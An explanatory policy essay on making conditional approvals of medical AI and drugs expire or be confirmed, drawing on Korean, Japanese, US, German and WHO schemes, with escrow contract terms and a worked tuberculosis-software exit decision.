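In January 2026 the government opened an even faster route, which takes as little as 80 days. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it covers 199 types of device, 113 of them digital, including AI software. Makers must submit stronger clinical evidence for device approval than before. Hospitals can then use the product for up to three years at patients' expense, though the ministry can start an assessment earlier if it is worried about the cost to patients.

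The first assessments of AI tools that hospitals had used on temporary terms were due in November 2026. Edaily's *First New Health Technology Assessment Results Are Coming* (2026) reports that the outcome decides whether a tool can move into national insurance or must stop billing patients. Vuno, whose DeepCARS software predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients, was one of the companies waiting. *Vuno Posts First-Half Sales of 12.2 Billion Won* (Hyun, 2026) reports that DeepCARS brought in 10.4 billion won of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, or about 85%.

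In October, about a month before the result was due, Vuno announced a large trial that randomly assigns groups of patients (Im, 2026, *Vuno Begins Large Randomised Trial of DeepCARS*). The assessors may have had other studies to go on, but a scheme meant to collect strong evidence during early use would have had the trial running from the start.

When patients pay, hospitals and makers have little reason to hurry, because they earn the same whether or not the evidence is coming, and patients are in no position to demand it. A separate temporary insurance listing for AI imaging tools also left patients to pay 90% of the price (Lee, 2023, *Korea Health Policy News Update*). In July 2026, a study for the national insurance reviewer proposed sorting AI tools by whether they deserve payment and rechecking them periodically. Insurance could then pay less for a tool that failed the check, or remove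 it from the list, according to MDREX.

### Japan's two steps

Japan can approve medical software in two steps, limiting what the maker can claim at first. The regulator, the PMDA, can first approve the software for a narrow use because it performs well in tests, even if its benefit to patients has not been established. The maker can get the second approval after collecting evidence from real use, according to the US International Trade Administration. PMDA guidance allows makers to apply earlier in development if they plan consistent safety measures for before and after launch.

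For example, the first approval might let a company sell software that measures the size of a shadow on a lung X-ray. The company would need the second approval before it could claim that the measurement helps doctors find tuberculosis. A company that never does the study for the second approval is left with a less valuable product, so it has a reason to finish, and the regulator doesn't have to take the product off the market. One weakness is that doctors may use the measurement for diagnosis anyway. The scheme was due to start in 2024, so it has little track record yet.

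### Thirty years of accelerated drug approval in the US

The US has the longest record of conditionally approving drugs. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The approval doesn't expire, so the FDA or the company has to withdraw it if the trial fails.

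By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 139 of these approvals (50%) to ordinary ones after studies confirmed a benefit, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*. Conversion took a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 (12%) had been withdrawn, leaving roughly 107 open. Among drugs that were later withdrawn, those approved between 1992 and 2001 had stayed on sale for a median of 10.4 years, and those approved in the following decade for 9.7 years.

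Cancer drugs show a similar pattern in more recent data. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, counted 66 cancer uses with accelerated approval between 2009 and 2022, of which 15 were withdrawn because the drug was no better than standard care. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in August 2025 were past their trial deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. The withdrawn uses that had relied on trials without a comparison group had stayed approved for five years on average, and one for ten.

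A product can also have its approval confirmed without direct evidence that it helps patients. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes the criticism that some confirmatory trials again use surrogate measures instead of measuring whether patients live longer or better. AI tools have their own surrogates, such as agreement with doctors. If a regulator requires more data on agreement as a condition of approval, it could get a larger study of the same uncertain measure.

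Trials that finish later also tend to show less benefit. For cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2022, trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years to finish and the others took 3.9, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. A large effect shows up sooner in a trial, and a company with good results has good reason to publish them. A regulator can't conclude from a delay that a tool doesn't work, but it has less reason to grant an extension when the maker can't explain the delay.

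Starting the confirmatory trial earlier probably helps. In 2014 the FDA said it expected the trial to be under way, or its final design agreed, when it granted accelerated approval. Drugs approved in the last decade of the analysis took a median of 2.3 years to convert to full approval, but that figure leaves out the slower drugs that had not yet converted.

### WHO emergency listing

A country with a weak regulator can also use WHO's emergency listing, a conditional route set up after the 2014 Ebola outbreak for vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests that are not fully licensed but are urgently needed in a public health emergency. WHO reviews the available evidence and lists a product for a limited time, and the maker commits to finishing its studies and applying for prequalification. Each country decides whether to allow the product.

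WHO's emergency listing works well for small agencies because WHO reviews the file and follows up on missing evidence. It is much less useful for AI because it covers tests on samples such as blood or sputum, but not software that reads chest X-rays or language models that advise nurses. It also requires an emergency, while most medical AI is for everyday care. A ministry can still copy WHO's terms, particularly the promise to apply for a full assessment.

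### What makes conditions hold

| Scheme | Entered on conditions | Confirmed | Removed or withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German apps, 2020–2025 | 60 | 34 | 16 | 20 months on average to a decision |
| South Korean early entry, 2016–2024 | 87 | Not published | 10 | Up to seven years by switching schemes |
| US accelerated approval of drugs, 1992–2021 | About 278 | 139 | 32 | 3.2 years to confirm, about ten to withdraw for the older drugs |

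Germany removed failed products much faster than the FDA did, though the comparison is rough because a study of a sleep app takes months and a trial of survival in cancer takes years. German law requires BfArM to remove an app that has no proof after 24 months, and no app except sinCephalea stayed provisional for more than 29 months. The FDA had no such deadline to enforce, and either the agency or the company selling the drug had to start a withdrawal.

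Germany pays the most for an app in its first year, before its benefit is proven, so a company with a doubtful app can collect a year's income and then leave. A low first-year price, followed by a high price after proof, would have required companies to believe in their products before entering.

The threat of withdrawal also has to be believable. Sixteen removals probably convinced German makers that BfArM would act. In Korea, rejecting one tool could cost a company most of its income, and hospitals that rely on it would have to reorganise their wards. Officials will find rejecting a tool much harder in the seventh year than in the first.

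### Using contracts instead of a device law

A weak regulator can get automatic expiry fairly easily by requiring an expiring licence key in its purchase contracts. Officials might still sign renewals out of habit, but the contract can prevent this by requiring the study report to be attached to any renewal.

Payment is the next lever. Suppose a ministry buys tuberculosis software at $1 per X-ray and expects 100,000 X-rays in a year. It pays 50 cents for each and puts the other 50 into an account that the maker can't touch until the software passes its accuracy study. By the end of the year the account holds $50,000. If the study costs the maker $30,000 and the maker's chance of passing is *q*, running it pays off when

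*q* × 50,000 > 30,000,

that is, when *q* is above 60%. If passing also brings a renewal worth $100,000 in profit, the maker should run the study at any chance above 20%. If the ministry holds back only 25 cents and promises no renewal, the study never pays for itself. A ministry can therefore check before signing whether its condition gives the maker a reason to comply.

Keeping the money in a separate account avoids the German problem of reclaiming it from a bankrupt company. But small local companies may not survive a year on half pay. For them, a donor could pay for the study directly, and the ministry could hold back less.

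Donors could help a small agency enforce its deadlines. The Global Fund could require that its grants for AI tuberculosis screening pay only for software with current national permission. A company that might ignore a ministry's letter would respond if the payments stopped. The grant should still cover sputum tests and treatment for people the software has already flagged. Because donors have their own targets, the agreement needs to state clearly that they can't keep a tool running after the agency has let its permission lapse.

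Withdrawing approval is the hardest penalty to impose, and whether a ministry can do it depends mostly on whether clinics have an alternative. Several companies sell tuberculosis software, so a ministry can credibly threaten to change supplier. It can't credibly threaten to drop the only symptom checker in Kinyarwanda. In that case, it should threaten a milder penalty that it is willing to impose, such as a lower price or a narrower permitted use.

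These contract terms do not apply to private hospitals that buy software with their own money. For those hospitals, the ministry needs at least the basic legal power to stop sales, or an insurer that refuses to pay for tools without a current permission.

### A worked exit decision

Suppose the tuberculosis pilot has finished with mixed results. To pass, the AI tool had to find at least 90% of cases with no more than 30% false alarms. The university tested it on 150 stored X-rays from people with tuberculosis, and two mobile units screened 1,000 people each. The plan required the university to report results separately for people with HIV and for each unit.

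| Result | Figure | Against the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, everyone | 136 of 150 (91%, interval 85–94%) | Met |
| Cases found, people without HIV | 105 of 110 (95%) | Met |
| Cases found, people with HIV | 31 of 40 (78%, interval 62–88%) | Missed |
| False alarms, unit 1 | 24% | Met |
| False alarms, unit 2, with an older X-ray machine | 41% | Missed |
| False alarms, both units | 32.5% | Missed |

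The ministry can't approve the software without conditions, even though it found 91% of cases, because it missed the overall target for false alarms and chance is unlikely to explain its poor results for people with HIV. Refusing approval would also be hard to justify if unit 1 serves districts without a radiologist, because the software meets the ministry's requirements there.

A sensible decision treats the two units differently. Unit 1 and others with the same type of machine get conditional approval for 12 months, for people aged 15 and over. Everyone with HIV gives a sputum sample whatever the software's score. If one in ten people screened has HIV, that adds about 760 tests per 10,000 people screened, since the software would already have flagged roughly 240 of the 1,000 people with HIV.

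Unit 2's test is extended by three months, and the unit goes back to asking about symptoms in the meantime. The maker may propose a higher threshold for the older machine, but the university first has to check, on stored X-rays from that type of machine, how many more cases the higher threshold would miss. Another 1,000 people then go through the unit, enough to measure the false alarm rate to within about three percentage points.

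The maker's condition is a study of the software's accuracy in people with HIV. Like the earlier accuracy test, it needs about 139 cases, here people with both HIV and tuberculosis. If unit 1 screens 15,000 people a year, of whom 1,500 have HIV and 3% of those have tuberculosis, it will find about 45 cases. At that rate, the study would take about three years and miss the 12-month deadline for a reason unrelated to the software. The university should also collect X-rays from HIV clinics, and the ministry should confirm that the clinics have enough cases before it signs.

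Under the document's terms, if the software passes the study, people with HIV no longer need a sputum test when its score is low. If it fails, that requirement becomes permanent, much as some German apps kept their listing with a narrower scope. If the maker does not submit a study, the permission ends and the ministry buys from a competitor.

Splitting results this way is only fair because the plan named the groups beforehand.

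### Signs that a temporary scheme has become permanent

A single late study is normal. The following signs suggest that the scheme no longer ends anything.

- **Most products need the extension,** as they did in Germany. Either the first deadline is unrealistic or nobody takes it seriously.
- **Deadlines pass without consequences,** as they have for some American cancer drugs. Few removals can also mean that a scheme is young, so the number overdue tells an agency more.
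- **Products move to another scheme when their time runs out,** as they can in Korea. A limit on total time, counted from the first paying patient, would stop this.
- **The decisive study starts near the end.** The agency should ask for the first patient's date when it grants the permission.
- **Advertising drops the word "provisional".** The German insurers found makers claiming "clinically confirmed" effectiveness for apps still on trial. Indonesia's "Recommended" label invites the same mistake without any false claim by the company.
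- **Clinics can't work without the tool.** If staff who used to read the X-rays have left, the ministry has lost its threat of withdrawal, whatever the contract says.

An agency can track most of this on one public page that lists each tool, its expiry date, the study still required and the number of extensions so far. Hospitals could check the page before buying a tool, and journalists could see which dates had passed.

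The scheme also needs an end date. A decree could lapse after three years unless the minister reports how many tools entered, how many proved their benefit and how many left. If none has left, parliament should ask whether every tool was good or the agency had no practical way to remove a bad one.
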